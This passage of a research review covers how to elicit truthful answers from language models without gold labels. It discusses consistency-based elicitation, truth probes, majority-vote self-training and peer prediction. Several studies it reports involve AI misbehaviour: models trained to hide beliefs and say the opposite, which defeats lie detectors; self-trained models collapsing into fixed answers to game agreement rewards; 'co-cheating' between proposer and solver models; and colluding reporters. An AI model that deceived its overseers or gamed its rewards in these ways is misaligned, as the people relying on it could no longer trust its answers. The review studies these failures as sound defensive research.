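| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

The labels for Alpaca came from crowd workers, one per example, and the other datasets had gold labels. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant here, because a model that simulated popular opinion would do badly on common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether the benchmark was in the model's pretraining text. The web also contains many articles that debunk well-known myths, so recognizing those myths is easier than recognizing a misconception that nobody has corrected.

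They also built a task on which the method should fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the preference isn't "salient" to the model, which doesn't associate mentioning the sun with good poems. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which maximizing coherence amounts to choosing the labels with the shortest description, given what the pretrained model already represents. The method therefore finds the truth only when the truth is the easiest pattern for the model to describe.

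Later tests used data containing a pattern that was easier to learn than the intended one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) includes LIAR, a dataset with labels for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, all methods but one produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, again all methods but one matched toxicity labels about as well as labels for explicit content, or better. The tests covered methods that learn from labels on easy tasks as well as methods that use no labels. According to a companion post, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, no technique was reliable across all the challenges, which also included training sets with unequal numbers of true and false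 examples.

It isn't clear which part of ICM contributes most to its performance. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability and treat the contradiction check mainly as a way to prevent useless solutions, such as giving every example the same label. In the online discussion *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a person replicating the method reports that consistency mattered much more than Wen and colleagues suggest. Another comment there reports that methods like CCS did about as well as a version of ICM that uses probes.

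Wen and colleagues took gold labels, flipped enough of them at random to match the accuracy of ICM's labels, and put each set into a model's prompt as examples. ICM's labels worked better every time. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes did little additional harm because the model would have made many of them anyway. Labels of this kind bring out what a model has already learned but, unlike a held-out source, can't correct it.

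### Separating a claim from the fact that someone made it

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose changing how training data represent text, to build an AI system that estimates what is true without pursuing goals of its own. In their design, an ordinary document enters the data as a record that a source made a claim, with the author and date included. An example is "paper A asserts that raising PCSK9 activity raises the risk of heart disease". They use the plain form, "raising PCSK9 activity raises the risk of heart disease", for direct measurements, executed computations, proofs and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. The record that a source made a claim is true even if the claim is false, so the model can learn it without learning a falsehood.

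The model must then explain the records. For each record that a source asserted X, the possible explanations must include that X is true. Others might be that the author copied X or wanted it to be true. Training adjusts the probability of X according to how well X helps explain what the sources wrote. Afterwards, the user asks whether X is true, not what someone would say about X.

This resembles the Dawid–Skene method, in which a hidden truth also explains the votes of several sources, and it has the same weakness. A hidden variable named "X is true" might track whether X appears in a database that the sources copy, since that would explain the records equally well. Bengio and colleagues recognize that the variable's wording alone can't fix its meaning, and they make two assumptions. The first is that facts will tend to prevail as explanations, because one fact can account for statements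 in many contexts more briefly than a separate explanation for each. The second is that the distinction between claims and facts will generalize to new domains because of the structure of language. They describe both as premises that need empirical support. They also specify what converting documents into records must achieve, but they don't provide an algorithm for it.

One objection they discuss is that almost all text outside mathematics and science consists of claims, so the model may never learn what the plain form means there. They reply that the required explanation "X is true" gives the model practice with the plain form in every domain, while measurements and proofs anchor its meaning in some. This answers the concern about too little practice, but the model could still practice with the wrong meaning. Another objection is that some statements, such as moral claims, may have no truth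 value. The record that someone made such a statement is still true, but they offer no guarantee about the statement itself.

They also consider the problem of the human simulator. Their model has to write its explanations in ordinary language and give each statement a probability. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion makes these probabilities inconsistent, which raises the loss. They accept that a model's internal state might contain information it can't put into words, so they regard the problem as only partly solved.

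Language models can, to some extent, distinguish a claim from its source. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B learned from documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim, although the claim is false. The model acted as though it believed the claim only when its instructions identified it as Qwen3. It had evidently learned both that the claim was false and that Qwen3 believes it.

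### Truth probes and personas

If a model represents truth separately from its answers, a probe might reveal when the two differ. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. They answered that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings shifted with the answers, so a user relying on a probe to expose these false answers would also have been misled.

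Ghosh then removed the truth directions from the models' activations. If the answers depended on those directions, most of the persona's effect should have disappeared, but it shrank by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, yet accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. So a probe can predict an answer closely without measuring what produces it. Ghosh is fairly confident about the shift but less confident about the mechanism, and tested only linear probes.

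Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ask in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* whether role-playing changes what a model represents as true or only what it says. A companion post, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, describes a way to separate the two by comparing statements that a historical figure such as Darwin would have accepted with statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Because all the statements are false today, any difference in a probe's readings between the two groups should come from the persona.

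For now, probes aren't reliable enough to show which function a reranker has learned. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. The three detectors that use activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. A judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

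### Favoring correctness in a reranker

An engineer can make it more likely that the reranker learns to estimate correctness, starting with which source each vote came from. Take the ordinary candidate and the popular misconception from the earlier example, and add drug trials whose error rates don't depend on popularity (s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 for both):

| Candidate | Probability of being correct | Support from papers | Support from trials |
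|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Popular misconception | 0.30 | 0.775 | 0.380 |

A model that isn't given the source of each vote learns a weighted average of the last two columns. If papers and trials supply equally many votes, the misconception scores 0.58 and ranks below the ordinary candidate. If three quarters of the votes come from papers, it scores 0.68 and ranks first. The order reverses when papers supply more than about 61% of the votes, which is likely, since papers are much cheaper than trials.

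Including the source's name in the input lets the model learn the two columns separately. The engineer can then give papers and trials equal weight, however many votes each supplied. Training a separate model for each source also allows this. But if the engineer averages ranks instead of probabilities, these two candidates tie, because each comes first in one column. A third source that isn't affected by popularity would break the tie.

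A model that is given the source can learn to simulate the papers and the trials separately and fit the votes just as well, without forming an estimate of correctness that all its predictions share. Bengio and colleagues' first assumption implies that the model should learn the shared estimate once there are enough sources, because it then uses less capacity. Suppose that estimating correctness takes up 100 units of a model's capacity, plus 10 for the habits of each source, while simulating a source from scratch takes 30. Separate simulations then use less capacity than the shared estimate with three sources (90 units against 130), but more with six (180 against 160).

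A preference for simple models, such as a smaller network or a penalty on complexity, would then favor correctness. But it would also favor any other shared pattern that fits the votes and is simpler. If popularity takes only 20 units to estimate, a model built on it needs 80 units for six sources, half as many as one built on correctness. Simplicity helped in the earlier example, where a small model overlooked popularity, only because popularity was the harder pattern to learn. In the experiment by Yax and colleagues, the models learned to track consistency first, so stopping training early would have kept the wrong signal.

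Using more varied held-out sources can make popularity a worse fit to their votes. Research on probes offers some support for this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis (2026)* reports that probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and that probes trained on sycophancy failed to detect factual truth. Training on all the domains together still produced a direction that worked across them. The most useful candidates for training a reranker are those on which the sources disagree. If papers support a famous but false claim and a trial refutes it, a function that only predicts what the papers say gets the trial's vote wrong.

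It also helps if the training candidates resemble the ones the engineer wants to rank. According to a comment published with Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues' *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, starting with easy cases works poorly when the hard cases differ too much from them. The sources are also least likely to be wrong on easy cases, so these cases provide the least information about whether the model has learned to report what is true or what the sources say.

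Using varied sources doesn't help when all of them would support the same false claim. For instance, the genetics, cell experiments, trials and papers might all measure cholesterol when the question is whether patients live longer. A model that estimates correctness and one that predicts what the sources say would then fit every available vote equally well. Distinguishing them would require candidates whose correct answers are known independently.

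## What happens when candidates are optimised for agreement

So far, the step that proposes candidates has not used the reranker's scores. If a person reads a fixed list of ten candidates, the worst a flawed reranker can do is rank a false claim too high. If the user instead takes only the highest-scoring candidate out of thousands, the reranker's largest errors determine which one is chosen. And if the scores also train the model that writes the candidates, that model learns to write candidates that the reranker scores too high.

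### Picking the top of a larger pool

Random errors in the scores are enough to mislead a user. Suppose every candidate has a 50% chance of being correct, and the reranker's estimates of this chance have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest score is about 0.65 among 10 candidates, 0.75 among 100 and 0.82 among 1,000, but the chosen candidate still has a 50% chance of being correct.

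In that example, a larger pool only inflates the user's confidence. When errors are predictable, it also makes the choice worse. Suppose half of the candidates are correct and score 0.7, 49% are wrong and score 0.3, and the last 1% are popular misconceptions that score 0.9. This reranker has an AUC of 0.98, because a correct candidate outranks 49 out of 50 wrong ones.

| Candidates in the pool | Average score of the top candidate | Chance that it is correct |
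|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.71 | 92% |
| 64 | 0.79 | 53% |
| 256 | 0.88 | 8% |

Selection helps at first because a pool of eight almost always contains a correct candidate and rarely contains a misconception. A pool of 256 usually contains at least one misconception, and the reranker picks it. An engineer without gold labels sees only the middle column, which keeps improving as the pool grows.

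The top candidate would be the best choice from a pool of any size if the reranker had learned the probability of support exactly and the held-out source's errors were conditionally independent. More votes reduce the random errors in the first example, but not the misconceptions in the second.

### Agreement about redrawn charts

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) measured how closely agreement follows correctness when the right answers are known exactly. Their program, RENDEQ, generates some data and a question about them, computes the answer, and plots the data in eight charts with different colors, fonts and plotting software. A model then answers the question from each chart. Because all eight charts show the same data, any disagreement between the answers must come from the model.

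Three models each answered 1,050 questions about seven types of chart. For most questions, agreement was the share of the eight answers that matched the most common one. For numerical questions, it was the share close to the median.

| Model | Accuracy, one chart | Accuracy, eight charts combined | AUC of agreement | AUC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 70.1% | 0.864 | 0.771 |
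| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 62.6% | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 62.4% | 0.907 | 0.875 |

Agreement predicts correctness well here, and for two of the three models it does so better than the model's confidence, the probability the model assigns to its own words. Asking eight times about the same image barely helped, changing accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 points.

Most of the benefit to reliability came from switching the plotting software, which raised disagreement by 10 percentage points. The next most important change, to the labels on the bars, raised it by 4. In an earlier version of the experiment, a space in a folder name stopped one of the two plotting programs from working, so the other drew every chart. Without that variation, agreement seemed to be a worse predictor than confidence for all three models.

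Agreement can show that an answer is correct only if the wrong answers are spread out. If no wrong answer gets more than half of the wrong votes, none can get more than half of all votes, so an answer that does must be correct. If the limit is a third of the wrong votes, any answer with more than a third of all votes must be correct. If all the wrong votes can go to one answer, even a unanimous answer may be wrong. These thresholds apply to the model's long-run vote shares, which eight charts only estimate.

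The models' wrong votes tended to go to the same answer. On multiple-choice and similar questions where the most common answer was wrong, that answer typically received 67% to 75% of the wrong votes, and in 27% to 31% of these cases it received all of them. Among the questions with the highest agreement, 8% to 14% of the answers were wrong. When sources can only support or refute a candidate, only one wrong answer is possible, so no level of agreement can guarantee that the candidate is correct.

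The measured agreement is also slightly too high, because chance partly determines which answer is most common. Khanbayov and Kurban give an example in which a model gives one of four answers, with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. With two charts, the leading answer's share is 100% if the two answers match, which happens 34% of the time, and 50% otherwise. The average share is therefore 67%, although the most likely answer has a probability of only 50%. With eight charts, the average is still 54%.

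They then used agreement as a training target, fine-tuning the larger Qwen model on its own majority answers to 250 questions about five chart types and testing it on 100 questions about two other types. In all five runs, the model's answers agreed with each other more on the held-out types, but the accuracy of its combined answers fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points. Accuracy fell by 3.6 to 21.2 points even on the types used for training. Scatter plots were especially hard, and the original model read only 20% to 32% of them correctly. After fine-tuning, this stayed about the same in three runs and fell to between 0% and 6% in the other two.

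These results come from one fine-tuned model, one training setup and artificial charts, and the size of the drop varied a lot between runs. Khanbayov and Kurban also report that Kaya and colleagues found the opposite when they fine-tuned models on the consensus across altered versions of natural images, with accuracy improving on nine benchmarks. The two experiments used different models and combined the votes differently. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that such training helps only where agreement is already closely correlated with correctness, but this is still a guess because they did not repeat Kaya and colleagues' experiment.

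### Training on the majority vote

Researchers have studied this kind of training most thoroughly on math problems. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), a model samples many answers to each question. Each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The model trains on these rewards and then samples again. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that this training raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate on average than its majority vote had been before.

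On any one question, rewarding agreement only strengthens the answer that the model already prefers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of that answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not it is right. Larger samples don't help if the preference is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes the error caused by sampling too few answers from the error that remains with unlimited samples. If a model is right 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers, a majority of 15 samples is right 21% of the time, and a majority of 65 only about 5%.

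Wilson and colleagues attribute the gains to the way each training step combines the adjustments from a whole batch of questions. A question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The correct majorities push the model in a shared direction, so their effects add up, while the effects of the wrong majorities largely cancel out if they push in unrelated directions. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update was expected to make correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

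In a test of this, flipping up to 30% of the gold labels at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. The rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. This matches the earlier result about conditional independence, because flipping 30% of labels at random is equivalent to learning from a source with s = 0.7 and f = 0.3. Errors that follow a common pattern may also explain the chart results, if the model misreads many scatter plots in the same way.

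The explanation applies to single training steps. Over a whole training run, gold labels still produced a better model, and Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when the same questions come up repeatedly.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for longer with the same kind of majority-vote reward, and the method collapsed. On two of their three training sets, accuracy on new problems reached about the same peak as with gold labels. On the third and hardest, it rose for 400 to 600 steps, reached 75% of the gold-label result, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by one fixed answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward because all of its answers to each question agree.

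Three methods prevented or delayed the collapse. The first is to stop training when accuracy drops on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of the data was enough for this set. The second is to train on the easiest third of the problems, which can be selected by how often the model's answers to each problem agree. The third is to collect the majority votes once, from the original model, and keep them fixed. This gave about the same accuracy as updating the votes continually, and training remained stable. Votes from a held-out source are also fixed.

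Fixed votes still contain the original model's mistakes, but an outside check can remove some of them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a popular wrong answer gains votes in every round until a tool-based check corrects it.

In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) try to limit the damage without outside evidence. Their system samples ten solutions and shows a frozen copy of the model one that has the most common answer. The model being trained learns to match the frozen copy's word-by-word predictions without seeing that solution. Guo and colleagues recognize that a "false consensus" would train the model to repeat its own errors, so they add a small penalty when a solution with a minority answer becomes more likely than it was under the original model.

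| Average accuracy on five contest math benchmarks | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.7% | 52.0% |
| Majority-vote reward | 31.4% | 52.7% |
| Learning from the consensus only | 34.4% | 53.7% |
| With the penalty on minority answers | 36.1% | 54.6% |
| Same approach with gold solutions | 35.8% | 54.8% |

The penalty helps on average, but it doesn't distinguish a false consensus from a true one. When the majority is wrong, the penalty counts against the correct solution, which is in the minority. Guo and colleagues keep the penalty small for this reason.

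Training on random rewards can raise accuracy, so higher accuracy after training on votes doesn't prove that the votes were informative. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a language model on the same answers to math problems, with rewards assigned at random. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. In 16 runs per condition, the later version gained an average of 4.5 or 13.7 points, depending on which version had written the answers, and its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. The earlier version gained only 0.6 or 2.9 points. Random rewards seem to bring out abilities that a model already has. An engineer who trains a generator on votes should therefore repeat the run with the votes shuffled and attribute only the difference to the votes.

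### Models that reward each other

A second model can supply the votes instead. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two language models answer the same questions, and each earns a reward for matching the other's majority answer. The models share no parameters, and in the strongest version they come from different families and one sees rephrased versions of the questions. All the models in the table trained only on math problems, and their scores are averages over seven benchmarks in math, programming and science.

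| Model | Before training | Own majority | Other model's majority | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Training on the other model's votes gave higher average scores than training on gold labels, by 0.6 points or less for the two larger models. Qwen2.5-7B's gain comes mainly from the science benchmark (31.3% against 24.2%), and gold labels were slightly better on all three math benchmarks and two of the three programming ones. The clearer advantage is stability over longer training. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B ended about 22 points higher on MATH-500 with the other model's votes than with their own majority votes, which led to collapse.

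Yang and colleagues also prove when training for agreement works on a question with two possible answers. A model that trains on its own majority answer ends up always right if it starts with more than a 50% chance of being right, and always wrong if it starts with less. Two models that learn equally fast from each other both end up right if their starting chances add up to more than 100%, and both wrong if they add up to less. Models that start at 90% and 20% therefore both end up right. Models that start at 60% and 30% both end up wrong, although the first would have ended up right if it had trained on its own majority answer.

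The benefit of pairing two models depends on their being wrong about different questions, but models from different companies often share errors. At the end of training, the two models' majority answers agreed on 79.8% of questions for pairs from the same family, 68.4% for pairs from different families and 60.4% when one model also received rephrased questions. Across 12 runs, pairs that agreed less gained more. Models from the same family quickly converged on the same answers during training, so they could correct few of each other's errors.

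Liu avoids that drift by using the votes of a panel of other models only to select training data. A model sampled several solutions to each problem and trained on those that matched the panel's consensus. This raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 when it used its own majority and 5.5 with gold labels. However, training on the panel's choices slightly lowered its accuracy on two other benchmarks with different kinds of questions.

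### When the loop also writes the questions

Some systems generate their own questions as well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied one such system, Dr. Zero, in *False Frontiers*. A proposer reads a document and writes a question and an answer, which serves as the label. A solver sees only the question, searches for the answer, and trains on the proposer's label. The proposer is rewarded for questions that are difficult but not impossible. Its reward is highest when only one of the solver's five attempts matches the label, and zero when all or none match. The proposer can therefore earn a reward for a wrong label if some, but not all, of the solver's attempts give the same wrong answer.

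Chen and colleagues ran the loop for three rounds, then had GPT-6 Astra check the labels and the solver's answers against the original documents, without using the results in training. In the first round, the solver matched a wrong label in 0.4% of cases with a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.3% with a 9-billion-parameter one. By the third round, these rates had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%. Chen and colleagues call this "co-cheating", though they don't mean that the models coordinate on purpose. The solver learns a mistake from a document's label and repeats it on later questions about that document, which rewards the proposer for the same mistake.

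Checking the labels more carefully helped only a little. In one variant, the model answered each question three times with the document and three times without it, and the system kept the question only if the two majority answers matched. This reduced false agreement only to 5.7% and 7.2%, probably because all six answers came from the same model.

The main remedy, CrossFit, divides the documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. When the proposer writes a question from a document in one group, the solver trained on the other group attempts it, so the solver that scores a question has never trained on a label from the same document. False agreement fell to 3.0% and 3.7%, and combining CrossFit with the six-answer check reduced it to 2.0% and 1.7%. Average accuracy on seven outside search benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 48.8% for the smaller model and from 42.8% to 51.2% for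 the larger one.

The proposer writes different questions when its rewards change, which could account for some of the improvement. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues fixed 3,000 questions and their labels and changed only what the scoring solver had trained on:

| Scoring solver's training data | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
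| Questions from all documents | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Half of the questions, split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Questions from the other group of documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Using a separate solver makes almost no difference if it has learned from the same documents. Splitting the questions at random is not much better, because two questions about the same document can end up on opposite sides of the split and both be affected by the same mistake. PoPS leaves out whole chromosomes for the same reason.

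CrossFit uses held-out evidence inside a loop. The solver that scores the labels from one group of documents isn't trained on those labels, so it can't agree with a wrong label just because it memorized it. A wrong label now tends to cause disagreement. One sign is that the solver more often gave a correct answer but got no credit because the label was wrong. For the smaller model, the rate rose from 2.0% to 3.8%.

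Both solvers start from the same pretrained model and search the same web, so they can still share errors that predate the loop. Documents in different groups may also repeat the same false claim. The main solver still trains on all the labels. In the last round, about 18% of the labels the auditor could check were still wrong for the smaller model, and 15% for the larger one. The auditor couldn't settle about 14% of cases, and because it is a language model, it may share some errors with the models it checks. CrossFit also increased compute by 72% to 79%.

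### Peer prediction

Economists have studied the related problem of how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. Peer prediction pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen) applies the idea to language models and introduces it with a puzzle about how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes when it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, not the obvious 3 (the ratio of the circumferences), because going around the larger circle adds a turn. The question appeared in a 1982 American college entrance exam whose official answer was wrong.

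Suppose Alice answers 4 to a puzzle and Bob answers 3, and each also guesses the other's answer. Alice knows that 3 is a tempting mistake, so she correctly guesses that Bob will say it. Bob wrongly expects her to say 3 too. We can infer from these guesses that Alice knows more, even if we don't know the answer ourselves. A majority vote would fail here if most people answered 3.

This assumes that both people are honest, reason well and start from the same background beliefs. If we reward Alice for predicting Bob and for being hard to predict, she can predict him carefully and answer the puzzle at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore consider rewarding Alice according to how much her answer helps a third person, Carol, predict Bob's answer. They reward Carol for accurate predictions. But if Alice knows something that neither Bob nor Carol has any information about, she gets no reward for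 reporting it.

A further problem is that people can earn more by agreeing on something irrelevant. Suppose two reporters judge claims about genes, half of the claims are true, and each reporter is independently right 80% of the time. Paying them whenever their reports match would reward both for always saying "support". We can fix that by subtracting how often their reports on two different claims match:

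| What both reporters do | Match on the same claim | Match on different claims | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report their honest judgment | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "support" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Say "support" if the gene is famous | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The third row assumes that half of the genes are famous and that fame has nothing to do with whether a claim is true. The reports are then useless, but they earn almost three times as much as honest ones. Both this arrangement and honest reporting are equilibria, meaning that neither reporter can gain by being the only one to change their reports. Training two models on such payments could lead them to the useless reports without any planning.

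Qiu and colleagues suggest making collusion harder by using a large, varied group of reporters that includes people. They call such measures "more like heuristics than robust solutions" and leave the problem open.

Training a reranker on a held-out source resembles peer prediction in which only one side receives a reward. The result of a drug trial doesn't change to match the reranker's prediction, so training can't lead both to depend on a shared signal such as fame. The reranker will still use fame if fame predicts trial results, but it can't make fame more predictive. This protection disappears if the held-out source is a model that trains on the reranker's scores.

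## Checking the reranker against a small set of known answers

Agreement with fixed votes from an outside source isn't enough to show that a reranker ranks by correctness, because a reranker that also predicts the source's mistakes usually matches new votes from that source even better.

The earlier popularity example compared a small model that didn't use popularity with a larger one that did. The next table adds a model that uses only popularity, as well as votes from drug trials whose errors are unrelated to popularity (s = 0.8 and f = 0.2).

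| Model | AUC on new votes from papers | AUC on votes from trials | AUC on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Evidence and popularity | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Popularity only | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trials and the gold labels both favor the evidence-only model, while the papers favor the one that also uses popularity.

### Drawing the audit set

An audit set is a small sample of candidates whose correctness people have checked by a trusted method. It has to stay out of training and every model design decision, since a reranker tuned on these candidates will score better on them than on others.

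Suppose an engineer labels n randomly drawn top choices from the reranker and finds that a fraction p are correct. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% correct, 100 labels give a margin of about ±8 percentage points, and 400 give about ±4.

Checking the reranker's order requires labels from the whole list. A simple random sample would consist mostly of low-scoring candidates that nobody will use, so it is better to divide the candidates into bands by score and label a random sample from each. The share of correct candidates should rise from each band to the next higher one. With 100 labels per band, a rise from 60% to 80% is clear, because the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80% would take more than 500 labels per band.

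The top band should be as narrow as the user's selection. In the earlier example, where 1% of candidates were popular misconceptions with very high scores, 96% of the top quarter would be correct, but the top candidate from a pool of 256 was wrong 92% of the time. Someone who checked only the top quarter would miss this problem, which would be obvious from checking the candidates that users actually pick.

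These margins assume that the engineer fixes the number of labels in advance. Someone who keeps looking at the results and stops when they seem precise enough needs wider intervals. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses intervals that remain valid under such monitoring. On 30,908 image labels, 8.1% of which were wrong, its two methods needed medians of about 1,400 and 1,540 checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 points. A fixed-size sample would need about 740 at the same confidence level.

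### Looking where truth and support differ

The most useful candidates to audit are wrong ones with strong support and correct ones with weak support. Nobody can identify them all in advance, but some are easy to suspect, such as a famous gene with a high score, a claim that most sources support but one independent source refutes, or a little-studied gene with a low score and one strong piece of evidence.

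Suppose 5% of the candidates concern famous genes and 30% of those are correct. A random sample of 200 candidates would contain about 10 from this group, giving a margin of error of ±28 points for the group. Labeling 100 candidates from the group would reduce the margin to ±9 points.

Oversampling some groups distorts the overall error rate, so the engineer has to weight each group by its real size. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a software security benchmark in which language models labeled the tasks. Reviewers checked 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of labeling agreed, sampling more heavily from suspicious categories. They found two errors, or 2.2% of the sample. Both were in a category of 149 tasks, of which they had checked 25. The weighted error rate is therefore 2/25 × 149/1,400, or 0.85%.

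If n random checks of a group find no errors, the group's true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a rule of thumb called the rule of three. For example, if an engineer randomly checks 100 of 9,000 low-scoring candidates and finds no correct ones, the 9,000 could still include about 270 correct candidates. Part of the audit should remain random, because oversampling can only find the kinds of mistakes that somebody suspected.

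### Testing whether sources err together

With an audit set, the engineer can estimate how often the held-out source supports correct candidates (s) and wrong ones (f), again weighting the bands by size. If the true rates are 0.8 and 0.3, about 40 labels, half of them for correct candidates, are usually enough to show that s is greater than f. Measuring the size of the gap takes more labels, and 400 give an estimate of 0.50 ± 0.08.

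The audited wrong candidates also show whether two sources tend to make the same mistakes. If each source supports 20% of the wrong candidates and their errors are independent, both should support about 4 out of 100. Nine or more joint errors would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The same test applies to correct candidates, with joint refutations counted as the errors.

This test needs many wrong candidates. If 80% of 400 audited candidates are correct, only 80 are wrong. The test is also nearly useless for accurate sources. If two sources each err on 5% of wrong candidates, and their errors are independent, both will err on the same candidate only once in 400 wrong candidates, on average.

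A more direct test compares s and f across bands of the reranker's scores. Both should be the same in every band if the held-out source's errors are unrelated to the visible evidence. In the popularity example, the larger model ranks all popular candidates above all ordinary ones. Papers support 70% of the wrong candidates in its top half and 20% of those in its bottom half. A sample of 50 wrong candidates from each half would easily reveal this difference. For the model that overlooks popularity, the rate is 45% in both halves. The papers' errors still depend on popularity, but they don't affect that model's ranking.

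### Withholding a family of sources

The engineer can also reserve a whole family of sources (all those with a common origin) and keep it out of the input, training and model selection. In the first table, the trials are the reserved family, and testing against them reverses the order of the two models.

Sources with different names can be closely related. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) notes that the LLMBar benchmark comes with judgments from 44 evaluators, made by combining a few language models with different prompts. Withholding one of the 44 would leave near-copies of it in the training data.

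One family can also dominate a dataset. The models in *Representable but Unlearned* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) predict how well short, chemically modified molecules called siRNAs switch genes off. Of the 2,927 measurements in the main benchmark, 1,924 (65.7%) come from one 2009 study. The next table compares models trained with and without that study. The outside test has 1,839 measurements from two patent families that neither version used for training. An R² of 0 means a model does as well as always guessing the average of the test data, and a negative R² means it does worse.

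| Model | Benchmark R², without the study | Benchmark R², with it | Outside R², without it | Outside R², with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | −0.001 | 0.079 | −0.020 | −0.171 |
| Graph neural network | −0.212 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.003 |
| Convolutional network | −0.187 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.011 |
| Average of the training data | −0.079 | −0.011 | −0.115 | −0.074 |

With the large study included, the decision trees score best on the benchmark but worst on the outside measurements, where even predicting the training average beats them. They do best on a second outside set, but it has only 118 measurements. The two versions were also tested on different benchmark measurements and differ in other training details, so the large study may not explain the whole change.

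The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. With the study included, the graph network's R² on the benchmark is 0.005 if each measurement has equal weight and −0.33 if each family of related studies has equal weight. An engineer should therefore report results for each family separately. Even then, this check can't detect a mistake that all the families share.

### Swapping the evidence

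A reranker that uses its evidence should change its scores when the evidence changes. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) tests this by swapping the evidence between items while keeping each question paired with its label. The drop in accuracy measures how much the result depends on having the right evidence.

| Dataset | Drop, simple word-based model | Drop, larger language models |
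|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 0.13 | 0.63–0.68 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | −0.01 | 0.26–0.37 |
| A version of HotpotQA (questions over several passages) | About 0 | About 0 |

The SNLI result shows that a model can fail this test because it is too weak to use the evidence. On HotpotQA, 578 of the 600 test items had the same label, so a model that saw only the questions was already right 97.5% of the time, and adding the evidence could raise accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

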